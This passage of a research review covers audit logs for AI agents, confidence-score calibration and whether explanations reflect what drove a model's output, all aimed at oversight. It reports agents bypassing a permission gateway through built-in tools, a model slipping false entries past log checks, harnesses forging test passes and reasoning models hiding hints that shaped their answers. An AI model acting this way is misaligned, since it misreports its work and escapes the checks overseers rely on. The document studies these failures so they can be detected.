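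Better cryptography does not help, because c never reached the part of the system that computes fingerprints. Numbering the entries can expose a later deletion by showing a gap, but it does not reveal that c was never logged, because the agent gives the next number to the next email it logs.

The model assumes that the audited party does not invent entries. Dropping this assumption only strengthens the result, because even more histories would fit the same log. The assumption that independent writers are accurate matters more in practice. If the mail gateway loses part of its own log, an auditor could wrongly conclude that every email complied.

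A single email can refute the claim if the records show the agent sent it and a complete list of permissions contains none for it. Supporting the claim is harder because it requires evidence that would have exposed any violation, which the audited party's own log cannot supply. Accountants have long handled this problem by tracing outside confirmations into the books. The benefits office could similarly compare its log with the print room's list of refusal letters.

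### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues apply the argument to a teaching example in which all the records are made up and no agent ran. A firm uses an agent that reads one client's folder, summarises it and emails documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". They first restate this as a requirement an auditor can check: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March must meet version 3 of policy P-7. P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a permission, called a grant, before the email goes out. The grant must name the recipient and include the attachment's fingerprint.

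The agent logs what it did, an authorization server logs the grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries. The March claim can be judged supported, contradicted or undecidable.

In state A the auditor has only the agent's settings. They include an approval step and allow email to any address, although the agent's task involves just one outside lawyer. The settings do not show what the agent sent, so the claim is undecidable.

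State B adds records for one email. The server logged at 10:02:11 that a user, Alvarez, approved a grant for a particular recipient and attachment. The gateway logged delivery to that recipient at 10:02:15, and the fingerprint it computed for the attachment matches. Three separately written records agree, so this email met the policy. The claim about March still requires the same match for every other delivery.

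In state C, an email goes to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from Alvarez in the chat window but doesn't name a grant. The gateway confirms the delivery, and the server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant covering the email. This contradicts the March claim, and no further record could change that. Someone may well have clicked "confirm", but the agent's own interface recorded the click, and P-7 requires a grant.

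In State D, another email also has no grant in the agent's log, but the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. The grant may have existed, so the verdict on this email is undecidable rather than a violation. This gives operators an incentive to lose logs, because losing the right hour can make a real violation undecidable. Zhao and colleagues have the auditor report the lost log as a separate failing, which reduces that incentive.

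In state E the agent's log is hash-chained and signed, and every check on it passes. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's record lists four from the agent's account. An auditor who had only the verified log would not have known about the fourth. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypasses the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict on that email stays undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected, shows who sent it.

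The case illustrates the method but does not test it. Zhao and colleagues propose testing it by planting known violations, deleting some of the records, signing the shortened log again and counting how often auditors reach the correct verdict.

### Planting omissions in a working agent

Dai and colleagues did something close to this with a running harness, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools and usually writes the log as well. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a programming harness, then modified aider to falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply, and in another 14 it added a statement, which the model never made, that all the tests had passed. The hash chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

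That result was certain in advance, because a chain will verify whatever the harness puts into it. The informative half of the experiment compared the harness's log with an independent record. A separate program sat between the harness and the model and logged every request and reply, while another logged every process that started and every file that changed. Anything in the independent record but missing from the harness's log was an omission, and anything in the harness's log but missing from the independent record was an addition or a change. The comparison found all 28 falsehoods.

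These were the easiest cases, because the researchers knew in advance what was false. In the harder tests, a script removed, changed or added one item in a copy of each log.

| Test | Altered logs found | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five log formats, some exemptions added after reading the logs | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| The same logs, with only the exemptions named beforehand | not reported | 37 of 115 |
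| Three harnesses running GPT-5.5, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The third row is the best evidence because nobody could tune the rules to the logs. The last row is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because the scoring script fixed in advance could not read one harness's database, so the count uses a corrected reading.

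Most of the 37 false alarms occurred because the output of a run's last tool never goes back to the model, so the record of model traffic does not contain it. Exempting this output stops these false alarms, but changes to it can then be missed. One of the two alterations missed in the third row changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in such an output. The process log holds the exit code, a number that shows whether the test program succeeded, but not the text of the program's output.

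The researchers also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to slip one false item into each of 100 logs. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. In the other 35, the model copied a genuine sentence to another place in the log, and every attempt passed under the original rules. A one-line fix to the rules then stopped all 50 attempts in the second round, although it wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one harness.

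A harness can also give the model false results. In a further 14 runs, modified software was set to change failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the log, so any false result appeared in both the log and the record of model traffic. Tests failed in 11 of these runs, and the exit codes revealed the change in all 11, with no false alarms in 14 comparison runs. Checking a log therefore requires a record of what the agent did as well as a record of what the model read and wrote.

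Some logs had omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the researchers ran as released, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In the GPT-5.5 runs, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from its logs. The researchers could not explain two of these, and the other 35 were missing either for this reason or because the harness rejected an argument. Across all five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader. This may be the most useful finding for a buyer, because no one involved was trying to hide anything.

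Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Twenty volunteers read altered and unaltered logs, with three people reading each copy. By majority verdict, they judged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the unaltered ones to be altered. Claude Sonnet 5, the best of three models at telling the two kinds apart, flagged 49% and 5%. It also called 7 of the 14 aider logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but did the same for 5 of 13 faithful logs. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, not professional auditors, who might do better.

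An independent logger also has to be impossible to bypass. Dai and colleagues confined the runs in the third row of the table to a network whose only exit was the logging program, and no outside connection succeeded. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks each tool call for permission and logs the decision. In tests with two agent systems whose built-in tools were still switched on, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway, so the gateway's log would have passed verification without containing the action.

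In *Hearsay* a single operator ran everything, including the independent record, and could have rewritten both records to make them agree. As a check, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs and found them identical to the independent record. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls. All the runs were programming tasks that took at most seven minutes, so agents that work for days, or in offices, are still untested.

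### Costs and crashes

Fingerprints need little time or storage. *Agent Flight Recorder* adds about 48 microseconds per event and takes 512 bytes, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. Zhang's prototype handles an action in under 1.3 milliseconds. The independent record in *Hearsay* delays each model call by about a millisecond. It needs at least 1.08 times the space of the log it checks, and took 2.78 times as the researchers stored it. The developers measured their own prototypes, mostly on artificial or short workloads. But a language model can take seconds to process a letter, so the benefits office would hardly notice these delays even if they were ten times longer.

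Writing an entry safely to storage takes longer. A computer normally holds new data in memory for a moment before writing it to disk, and a power cut in that moment destroys the data. If the system has already confirmed to the caseworker that the decision was recorded, the decision then has no log entry. The system must either wait for the disk before confirming or risk losing the entry, and Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, points out that no queue or cryptographic technique removes this trade-off. He measured both options on a laptop-class processor with four requests running at once.

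| When the system answers | Median time per request | Requests per second | Entry survives an immediate power cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disk confirms | 0.14 ms | 27,193 | Not guaranteed |
| After the disk confirms | 16 ms | about 242 | Yes, if the storage works as documented |

Waiting makes each request more than 100 times slower, but 242 requests per second is still about 20 million a day, far more than a benefits office handles. A busy online service might have to choose not to wait.

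Beshane's system gives the caller a signed receipt that records whether the entry had reached the disk. After a crash, the system discards an unfinished last entry, but it will not start if a finished entry is damaged or a sequence number is missing. If the applicant's refusal letter included a receipt, she could later demand the matching entry, and the office could not easily claim that it never existed. The log reference on the caseworker's screen could serve the same purpose, but only if it were signed and somebody outside the office kept it.

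Beshane acknowledges that the released code for an earlier published version of his system did not reproduce the performance claimed for it, and he rebuilt the system for that reason. Other prototypes may not have had such a check.

An investigator also has to find the right entry in the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* planted a failure in an artificial log and searched for the safety check that had evaluated the action. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of labelled fields returned just the correct entry. The developers wrote both the failure and the queries, so an investigator with a less well-defined question should expect worse results.

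### Erasing personal data

A log that nobody can change seems to conflict with an applicant's right to have her data deleted. The usual solution is to encrypt the letter, store it outside the chain, and put only its fingerprint in the log entry. The office can then delete the letter or destroy the key without changing the entry, so the chain still verifies. Kodathala's gateway works this way, clearing the encrypted content and leaving the rows in place.

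In *Agent Flight Recorder*, each event has its own key, so the operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. But the system derives these keys from one key per batch, so deleting a single event's key doesn't make that event unreadable to anyone who has the batch key, since they can compute the deleted key again. The operator has to destroy the batch key, which also removes access to the other events in the batch unless the operator first protects their keys anew.

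The fingerprint can also reveal guessable values, as Beshane warns. If an entry contains only an amount of savings, anybody can compute the fingerprint of every plausible amount and see which one matches. It is uncertain whether this kind of erasure satisfies European data protection law, and *Agent Flight Recorder* does not settle the question. Erasure also removes evidence the applicant may need. If she has her letter deleted and then appeals, the log can prove that the office received some letter on that date, but not what she wrote in it.

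### What stays outside the log

A complete log cannot establish whether an output was right because, as *AuditWeave* acknowledges, it preserves whatever the system captured, true or not. If the tax register credits the applicant with her mother's savings, the log will preserve the wrong figure and the refusal based on it. A signature on the entry shows that somebody with the key signed a statement about an output, but Beshane states that it does not prove which model ran or that it ran correctly.

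A log also cannot show what the approver understood. In the email case, a grant proves that Alvarez's account approved a certain recipient and attachment, but not whether Alvarez opened the attachment. Timestamps can offer a hint, since a caseworker who signs a ten-page file four seconds after opening it has probably not read it. A long interval is weaker evidence, because he may have been reading or doing something else. Asking for more approvals may make things worse. Zhao and colleagues note that confirming every action separately could encourage automation bias, and they prefer one approval for a clearly defined batch, which an auditor can check just as well.

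## Confidence scores tested against known answers

Researchers test the accuracy of real models' confidence scores on questions whose answers they already know. A model answers each question, and the researchers use ECE, the Brier score or AUROC to compare its scores with whether its answers were correct. No reviewer takes part, so the test measures only the accuracy of the scores.

The method needs an answer key, and much of what people ask language models to do has none. If the benefits office asks for a summary of a forty-page file, many summaries would be acceptable, and one could be right about the savings and wrong about the lodger. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider both measuring confidence and judging correctness unsolved for such open-ended work. There is no single target text whose probability could serve as the confidence score, and researchers haven't settled what counts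 as correct. The results below come from multiple-choice questions, short factual answers, forecasts and labels, so they apply more to a model's "grant" or "refuse" than to the written reason it gives.

### Stated confidence in 15 commercial models

In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 questions with four options each. A quarter of the questions describe physical scenes, such as somebody turning over a mug that has a marble inside and a hole in the bottom. Another quarter are calculations in which one rounding slip produces a plausible wrong option. The rest ask for a particular word from a well-known book, or for facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times,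 each time giving a letter for its answer and a whole number from 0 to 100 for its confidence. The researchers treated a refusal as a random guess at 25%, because leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hard questions look better.

Their baseline is a guesser who picks options at random and always states 25% confidence, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. As a second comparison, the last column below gives the Brier score, calculated from the published accuracies, that each model would have had if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

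| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with one fixed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

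Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, but the comparison favors the guesser. Its Brier score is good partly because an answer with a 25% chance of being right is easier to predict than one with a 67% chance. Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than the guesser, yet its confidence scores were clearly better than using the same fixed number for every answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were no better than a fixed number. An office would have done much better to ignore the scores from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which were almost always either about 25% or between 80% and 100%.

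The researchers conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. The Brier scores alone hardly support this, since Gemini tied with Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places and its score varied by 0.012 between runs. The last column is better evidence. Opus's confidence scores improved on a fixed number by 0.079 and Gemini's by 0.040, so more of Gemini's result came from getting answers right. Opus also had the lower ECE, at 0.069 against 0.086.

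The human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, had the lowest ECE, 0.053, but one person is weak evidence about people in general. A single author wrote all the questions, and they are private, so nobody outside the team can check them. On the unknowable questions, models typically stated 25% confidence but were right more often than that, so some answers were probably easier to guess than the author intended.

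ffrench-Constant and colleagues plan a public leaderboard for later releases. Their published results stop short of models such as GPT-6 Astra, and it would be unsafe to assume that newer models do better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was one of the most recent Google models in the test and did worse than both of the older Gemini 2.5 models.

More reasoning seemed to help in this test, up to a point. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort, and the last two are too close to separate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (2025) found the opposite on 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting was worse calibrated. Five leading models got between 64% and 69% of the questions right, and when they stated more than 90% confidence, they were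 wrong 27% of the time on average.

The two tests used different models and questions, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. The results may differ because extra reasoning can settle a calculation, but for a future event it may only add arguments for one outcome. Benefits decisions involve calculations, such as adding up four bank accounts, as well as questions that extra reasoning may not settle, such as whether a lodger is really a partner.

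### Scores bunched near the top

A review threshold is useful only if scores fall on both sides of it. Before the training experiment that lowered a model's ECE without raising its AUROC, Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of a large set of mathematics problems from three small open reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and scores clustered near the top of the scale even when the answer was wrong. Even in a model they had trained to be better calibrated, average stated confidence fell by only 9.7% between an easier and a harder set of problems, while accuracy fell by 39.1%.

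*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions and got 57.2% of them right. The AUROC of these scores was 0.554, close to chance. A measure of how evenly the model spread its probability over candidates for the first token had an AUROC of 0.701 on the same questions, so the output probabilities contained information about correctness that the stated confidence did not. An office that reviewed only the cases with stated confidence below a threshold just under the maximum would check about 2% of cases and miss nearly all the errors.

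Training can change this habit, with side effects. Cacioli's planned method lowered AUROC to 0.509 because it had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples from the training data. After he put them back, AUROC rose to 0.774. But the model then almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence, the answers it scored at 95% were right only 77.1% of the time, and its accuracy on the trivia questions dropped to 49.7%. He treats the improvement as exploratory because he made the change after seeing the first result. In a broader test of a similar idea, Wang and colleagues showed the model an equal number of examples for each confidence level before the main training. This improved calibration and ranking with five training methods across 16 sets of test questions, while accuracy stayed about the same.

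Ordinary training may encourage the bunching. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and training on human ratings both harm calibration even as they improve accuracy. They also cite the argument that most benchmarks give "I don't know" and a wrong answer the same score of zero, which makes a confident guess the better strategy. Confidence scores for reasoning models can also be computed from internal activity instead of asking the model for a number, but these have had modest results too. The best AUROC in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) was 0.672.

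### The same answer with three token scores

Token scores avoid the model's tendency to write high numbers. Researchers have often compared token scores with written ones, but their conclusions conflict. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) found a reason for the conflict by changing only how they measured the token score.

Kim and Kang tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. They prompted each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the correctness mark fixed. Next they fed the model different opening texts, each followed by that same answer, and computed how probable the answer's tokens were in each case. The same answer, such as "George Eliot", can therefore get several scores.

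| Text before the answer | Average AUROC of the token score |
|---|---|
| The question alone, followed by "Answer:" | 0.568 |
| The same, with "Answer:" moved to the start of the model's reply | 0.549 |
| The prompt that originally produced the answer | 0.757 |

Stated confidence has an average AUROC of 0.702 throughout because Kim and Kang held the stated scores fixed, so the constant figure doesn't show that stated confidence is the steadier signal. Its average is higher than the token score's in the first two rows and lower in the third. The original prompt gave the token score a better ranking in all 20 combinations. In eight of them, the better-performing score changed, and the statistical uncertainty was too small to explain the change.

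Most of the change came from the instruction. Asking for only a short guess, without mentioning confidence, was enough to put the token score slightly ahead. This is probably because a chat model would normally reply to a bare question with a full sentence, so a two-word answer is improbable there, however high the model's confidence in its content. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, so a review threshold of 0.80 would mean different things in the two cases.

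The calibration results were different again. The token score's average ECE was almost the same in both contexts, 0.309 and 0.308, because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The scores were mostly too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt. The original prompt therefore produced better calibration in eight of the ten combinations where the model got more than half the answers right, and in none where it got fewer. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer instead of accepting close variants, the difference in ECE between stated and token confidence changed by 0.181 after the bare question, but hardly at all after the original prompt.

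Whether token scores or stated confidence works better depends on the prompt, the measure, how often the model is right and how strictly its answers are marked. A buyer who reads that token scores beat stated confidence should ask which prompt the test used.

When a provider returns token probabilities along with an answer, they come from the prompt that produced the answer, which is the context where they ranked best. Problems are more likely if an office asks a model to score somebody else's decision, such as a caseworker's draft. Kim and Kang tested a version of this by supplying answers for models to rate. On average, stated confidence was only 0.056 higher for the correct reference answer than for a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of pairs the wrong answer scored higher. Replacing one accepted spelling of a correct answer with another raised confidence by 0.114, about twice the average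 gap between right and wrong answers.

The prompt had much less effect when the models chose from listed options. The difference in AUROC between the scores changed by only 0.043 on average, and which score was better never changed. This is encouraging for a system that picks between "grant" and "refuse". The study covered only short answers in English. None of the models reasoned before answering, and the largest had 72 billion parameters, so commercial models may behave differently.

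### Eight setups and one threshold

Public bodies also use models to sort text into categories. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) tested a review threshold on such a task. Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics. Human coders had already labelled the questions. She compared eight reasonable setups, which differed, for instance, in whether the prompt contained worked examples, named the historical period or asked the model to reason first.

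The setups had similar accuracy, matching the human labels between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time, but they gave different labels to 24.3% of the questions. Yorke then flagged every output with a score below 0.99 for human review, using the same threshold for all the setups.

| | Default setup | Step-by-step reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy of all outputs | 69.6% | 68.5% |
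| Accuracy of unflagged outputs | 83.6% | 68.7% |

Across the eight setups, the rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs. The percentages imply that under the default setup, about 240 of some 365 errors were among the 432 flagged outputs, so reviewers could have found roughly two thirds of the errors by reading a little over a third of the outputs. About one in six unflagged outputs was still wrong, despite a score of at least 0.99. With step-by-step reasoning, the same rule flagged about 11 outputs, which contained perhaps six of the 378 errors.

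A flaw in how Yorke extracted the scores explains an unknown part of this difference. Her program took the highest probability of any valid topic code at one selected token, and when the model wrote its reasoning first, that token could come before the final answer. The score was therefore not always the probability of the label, and she never calibrated it as a probability of being correct. Reading the right token might not have solved the problem, because a model that has just written a paragraph arguing for a label is almost certain to choose it, and the label's probability may reflect the paragraph more than the evidence.

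Agreement between the setups was not a safe substitute. All eight gave the same label to 908 questions, but that label differed from the human one for 191 of them. Treating unanimous agreement as a confidence score would have given these labels a score of 1.0, though only 79% matched the human ones. The setups all used the same model, so they shared its mistakes. Some of the 191 may be mistakes by the human coders, or questions with two defensible answers. In one question that split the setups, an MP asked for help for women facing violence and mentioned a refuge in financial trouble. The human coders and five setups chose "Law and Crime", while the other three setups chose "Social Welfare".

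Labels also changed between runs of the same setup. Yorke ran the default setup five times with randomness in token choice set to its minimum, and 5.4% of the questions changed label at least once. A case near a threshold could fall on either side of it depending on the run.

The test used GPT-4o, now an old model, on a single task. No reviewers took part, so nobody knows how many of the flagged errors a person would have corrected. Yorke originally ran 17 setups, but the raw outputs were lost when a cloud environment was deleted, and usable scores survived for only eight. The exact percentages are unlikely to apply to another system, but they show that a buyer cannot tell from a vendor's accuracy figure how many cases a threshold will send to review.

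### Which deployed models return token probabilities

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists log probabilities as unsupported for GPT-6 Astra in its 3 September entry, as the older rule about reasoning models suggested. The entries for later models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November, do not mention log probabilities.

| Model | Token probabilities | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No | OpenAI's changelog |
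| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Yes with reasoning switched off, but with faults | Tests by developers |
| Gemini 3 series | No | Reply on Google's developer forum |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | Test by a developer |
| Claude | No, requests have no effect | Anthropic's documentation from 2025 |
| Open models that an office runs itself | Yes | The office can compute them |

In tests that developers posted under *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, several GPT-5 series models returned the probability of the chosen token but produced a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. A deployer who gets this error cannot apply Dong's second rule, which compares the two most likely labels. Another developer reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the list of probabilities came back empty when he required the answer in a fixed format, which offices usually want when they feed a model's output into other software.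 OpenAI may have fixed either fault since.

Google appears to have deliberately withdrawn log probabilities from its newest Gemini models. A reply in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* states that they are "no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this is working as intended. Access could also end without notice. Developers in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* describe requests that worked one day and failed the next, and one of them also lost the feature on a 2.5 model. An office whose review rule relied on token scores would have had to stop routing cases or find another score the same day.

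Anthropic lists the request for log probabilities as "ignored" in a 2025 version of its guide for developers who call Claude through OpenAI's software. A program switched over from an OpenAI model would still get answers, but no scores and no error message to alert the office. If the program treats a missing score as "no reason to review", every case goes through without review. The safe default is to send any case without a score to a person.

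### Setting a threshold on one's own cases

The benefits office cannot determine from these results whether 0.80 is the right threshold. Kim and Kang advise setting a threshold in the context where the score will be used, and found that a correction fitted under one prompt did not carry over to another. The office therefore has to freeze the whole setup, including the model version, prompt, output format and score formula, before testing it.

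The office then needs past applications with reliable answers. Since the old decisions may be wrong, somebody should decide each application afresh without seeing the model's output. The sample also needs some documents that are hard to read. *ConfBench for Vision-Language Models on Document Extraction* notes that clean documents produce too few errors to assess calibration where accuracy is low, so its developers degraded their test documents in 20 ways. The office could include faint photocopies and handwritten letters, but it should record how common they are in practice, since a sample with too many of them would overstate the error rate.

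Suppose the office checks 1,000 applications that the system wanted to grant and finds 60 wrong. These invented figures show the calculation it needs.

| Threshold | Sent to a caseworker | Errors among these | Errors among grants that go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 120 | 30 | 30 of 880 (3.4%) |
| 0.90 | 250 | 42 | 18 of 750 (2.4%) |
| 0.95 | 450 | 50 | 10 of 550 (1.8%) |

Moving from 0.80 to 0.95 would stop 20 more wrong grants but require 330 more reviews. Whether that is worth it depends on how serious a wrong grant is and how much time the caseworkers have. The third column is also optimistic, because it is calculated as if caseworkers catch every error they are sent.

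If the office has promised that no more than 2% of automatic grants will be wrong, only the 0.95 threshold seems to pass. But ten errors in 550 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.9% to 3.3%. Even with no errors, the office would need a sample of about 150 cases to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 2%. Choosing the best of several thresholds on one sample also makes the chosen threshold look better than it is, so the office should confirm it on a second set of cases.

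The office should repeat the count for groups of applicants that might fare differently. It should also check how many different scores the system produces. If nine in ten cases score exactly 0.95, any threshold will send either nearly all cases to review or almost none. Running a few hundred cases twice would show how many cross the threshold by chance.

Yorke proposes that public bodies write the results into a short record. It would list the model version and setup, the cases tested and those left out, the review rule, the person responsible, and the events that trigger further action, including a new model version or a reworded prompt. She has not tested whether such a record improves anything.

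After launch, the office also has to check a random sample of the grants issued without review. Caseworkers see only the cases that score below the threshold, so they would miss it if the model started making mistakes with high confidence scores, for instance after a change in the savings limit.

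## Highlighted inputs and written reasoning tested against known causes

In ordinary use, nobody knows for certain why a model refused a particular applicant, so there is no known cause to check its explanation against. Researchers therefore plant something in the input or the training data, confirm that it changes the model's output, and check whether the explanation identifies it. For example, a benefits office could add the note "a colleague thinks we should refuse this" to a file the model had approved. If the model now refuses, the note is a known cause, and a faithful explanation should highlight or mention it.

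### How SHAP assigns credit

SHAP divides credit for a model's output among the parts of its input. Suppose a model gives a score for refusal based on only two facts in the letter.

| What the model knows | Score for refusal |
|---|---|
| Neither fact (average over earlier applicants) | 0.20 |
| Savings only | 0.70 |
| Lodger only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.90 |

1. Start with neither fact and add them one at a time. If savings come first, they raise the score by 0.50, and the lodger then adds 0.20.
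2. Repeat with the order reversed. The lodger now raises the score by 0.40, and savings add 0.30.
3. Average each fact's contributions. Savings get 0.40 and the lodger gets 0.30, which together make up the whole rise from 0.20 to 0.90.

With $n$ features, the credit of feature $j$ is an average over all $n!$ orders, where $v$ is the score and $B$ is the set of features that come before $j$ in a given order:

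$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \bigl[v(B \cup \{j\}) - v(B)\bigr]$$

SHAP also assigns credit that simple deletion misses. Suppose either fact alone raises the score to 0.90 and adding the other changes nothing. Deleting just one fact then leaves the score unchanged, but SHAP gives each fact 0.35. SHAP takes more computation, though. A letter with thirty sentences has more than a billion combinations of sentences, so software usually samples them or takes a shortcut.

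For a model that just adds up weighted features, the shortcut is exact. Each feature's credit is its weight times the difference between its value and the average. If each thousand in savings adds 0.03 to the score, and the applicant has 10 thousand where the average is 6 thousand, her savings get a credit of 0.12.

### From heatmaps to measured effects

Early tests of attribution used images. In 2018 Adebayo and co-authors replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, which destroyed what the classifiers had learned. Some methods still produced nearly the same heatmaps, so those heatmaps could not have explained the trained model. In 2020 Slack and co-authors showed that SHAP and LIME, a similar method, could produce innocent-looking attributions for a classifier that based its decisions on race. An attribution that omits race is therefore weak evidence of fairness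 if the vendor has a motive to hide bias.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a test for text models from Bastings and colleagues, who plant a shortcut by adding known trigger words to the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on them, and check whether an attribution method ranks them near the top. The same review reports that methods with good scores on technical measures often miss the words that people mark as evidence. This result is harder to interpret because the model may have used different words from the ones a person would use, a problem that planted words avoid.

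*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compares the credit assigned by SHAP and two related methods with measured effects inside GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. The researchers trained a small classifier to separate positive from negative film reviews using the 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder, and had the three methods assign credit to those features. They then strengthened 116 of the features one at a time and measured how much the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

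The three methods ranked the features fairly similarly, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They matched the measured effects much less closely. Correlations with the size of the effect were between 0.20 and 0.28, and none of the correlations with its direction differed reliably from zero. So a buyer can't conclude that either of two explanation tools is right because they agree. However, the methods explained the small classifier, while the effects were measured on the language model, so some of the mismatch may come from differences between the two models rather than errors in the explanations.

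Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they would know what caused a change in the model's output. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the changed features with an AUROC of 0.792. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the AUROC was 0.520, close to chance, even though the model's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of pairs. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. If the same holds for highlighting in letters, which they did not test, a caseworker would learn more from it about what a letter contains than about what it lacks, such as a medical certificate.

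Attribution is also harder to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. When the benefits system produces "refuse", its input includes that reasoning as well as the letter, so an attribution method may give most of the credit to a sentence the model has just written. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) calls it the "self-attribution fallacy" to read such credit as an answer about the prompt. To find out which part of the letter mattered, the caseworker's office has to change the letter and let the model reason afresh, which takes a full run for each change. If the office keeps the old reasoning in place, it learns only how much the letter still mattered once that reasoning existed.

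In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations produced after the fact are a mistake in principle. They reason that a completely faithful explanation of an opaque model would make the model transparent, so any separate explanation must be incomplete or of unknown faithfulness. They would rather have experts verify the outputs. Their argument counts against a display that claims to give the whole reason for a refusal. It has less force against a narrow claim, such as that one note changed the output, because the office can test that claim by removing the note.

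### Planted hints in multiple-choice questions

Written reasoning looks more like an explanation than highlighted inputs do, and researchers often treat it as one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using written reasoning (chain of thought) also presented it as a way to interpret the model. In medical AI, 16 of 42 papers did so.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this assumption in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the disclosure rates from this test as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space was not the reason. Training that rewarded correct answers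 improved disclosure only modestly before the gains levelled off. In a related experiment, models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the design with 12 open models and 498 questions.

1. The model answers a question with four options and no hint.
2. A program adds a hint that points to one of the wrong options, chosen at random, and the model answers again. One hint attributes the answer to a Stanford professor, another tells the model that it chose this option in an earlier conversation, and a third imitates a data file containing the answer key.
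3. If the answer switches to the hinted option, Young counts the hint as an influence.
4. For those cases only, Claude Sonnet 4 reads the trace and judges whether it shows the answer depending on the hint.

The five kinds of hint that added text changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs. The disclosure rate across these cases was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Disclosure did not clearly increase with model size. Young also scored the same traces with a keyword search, using a panel of three other models for the unclear cases.

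| Hint | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

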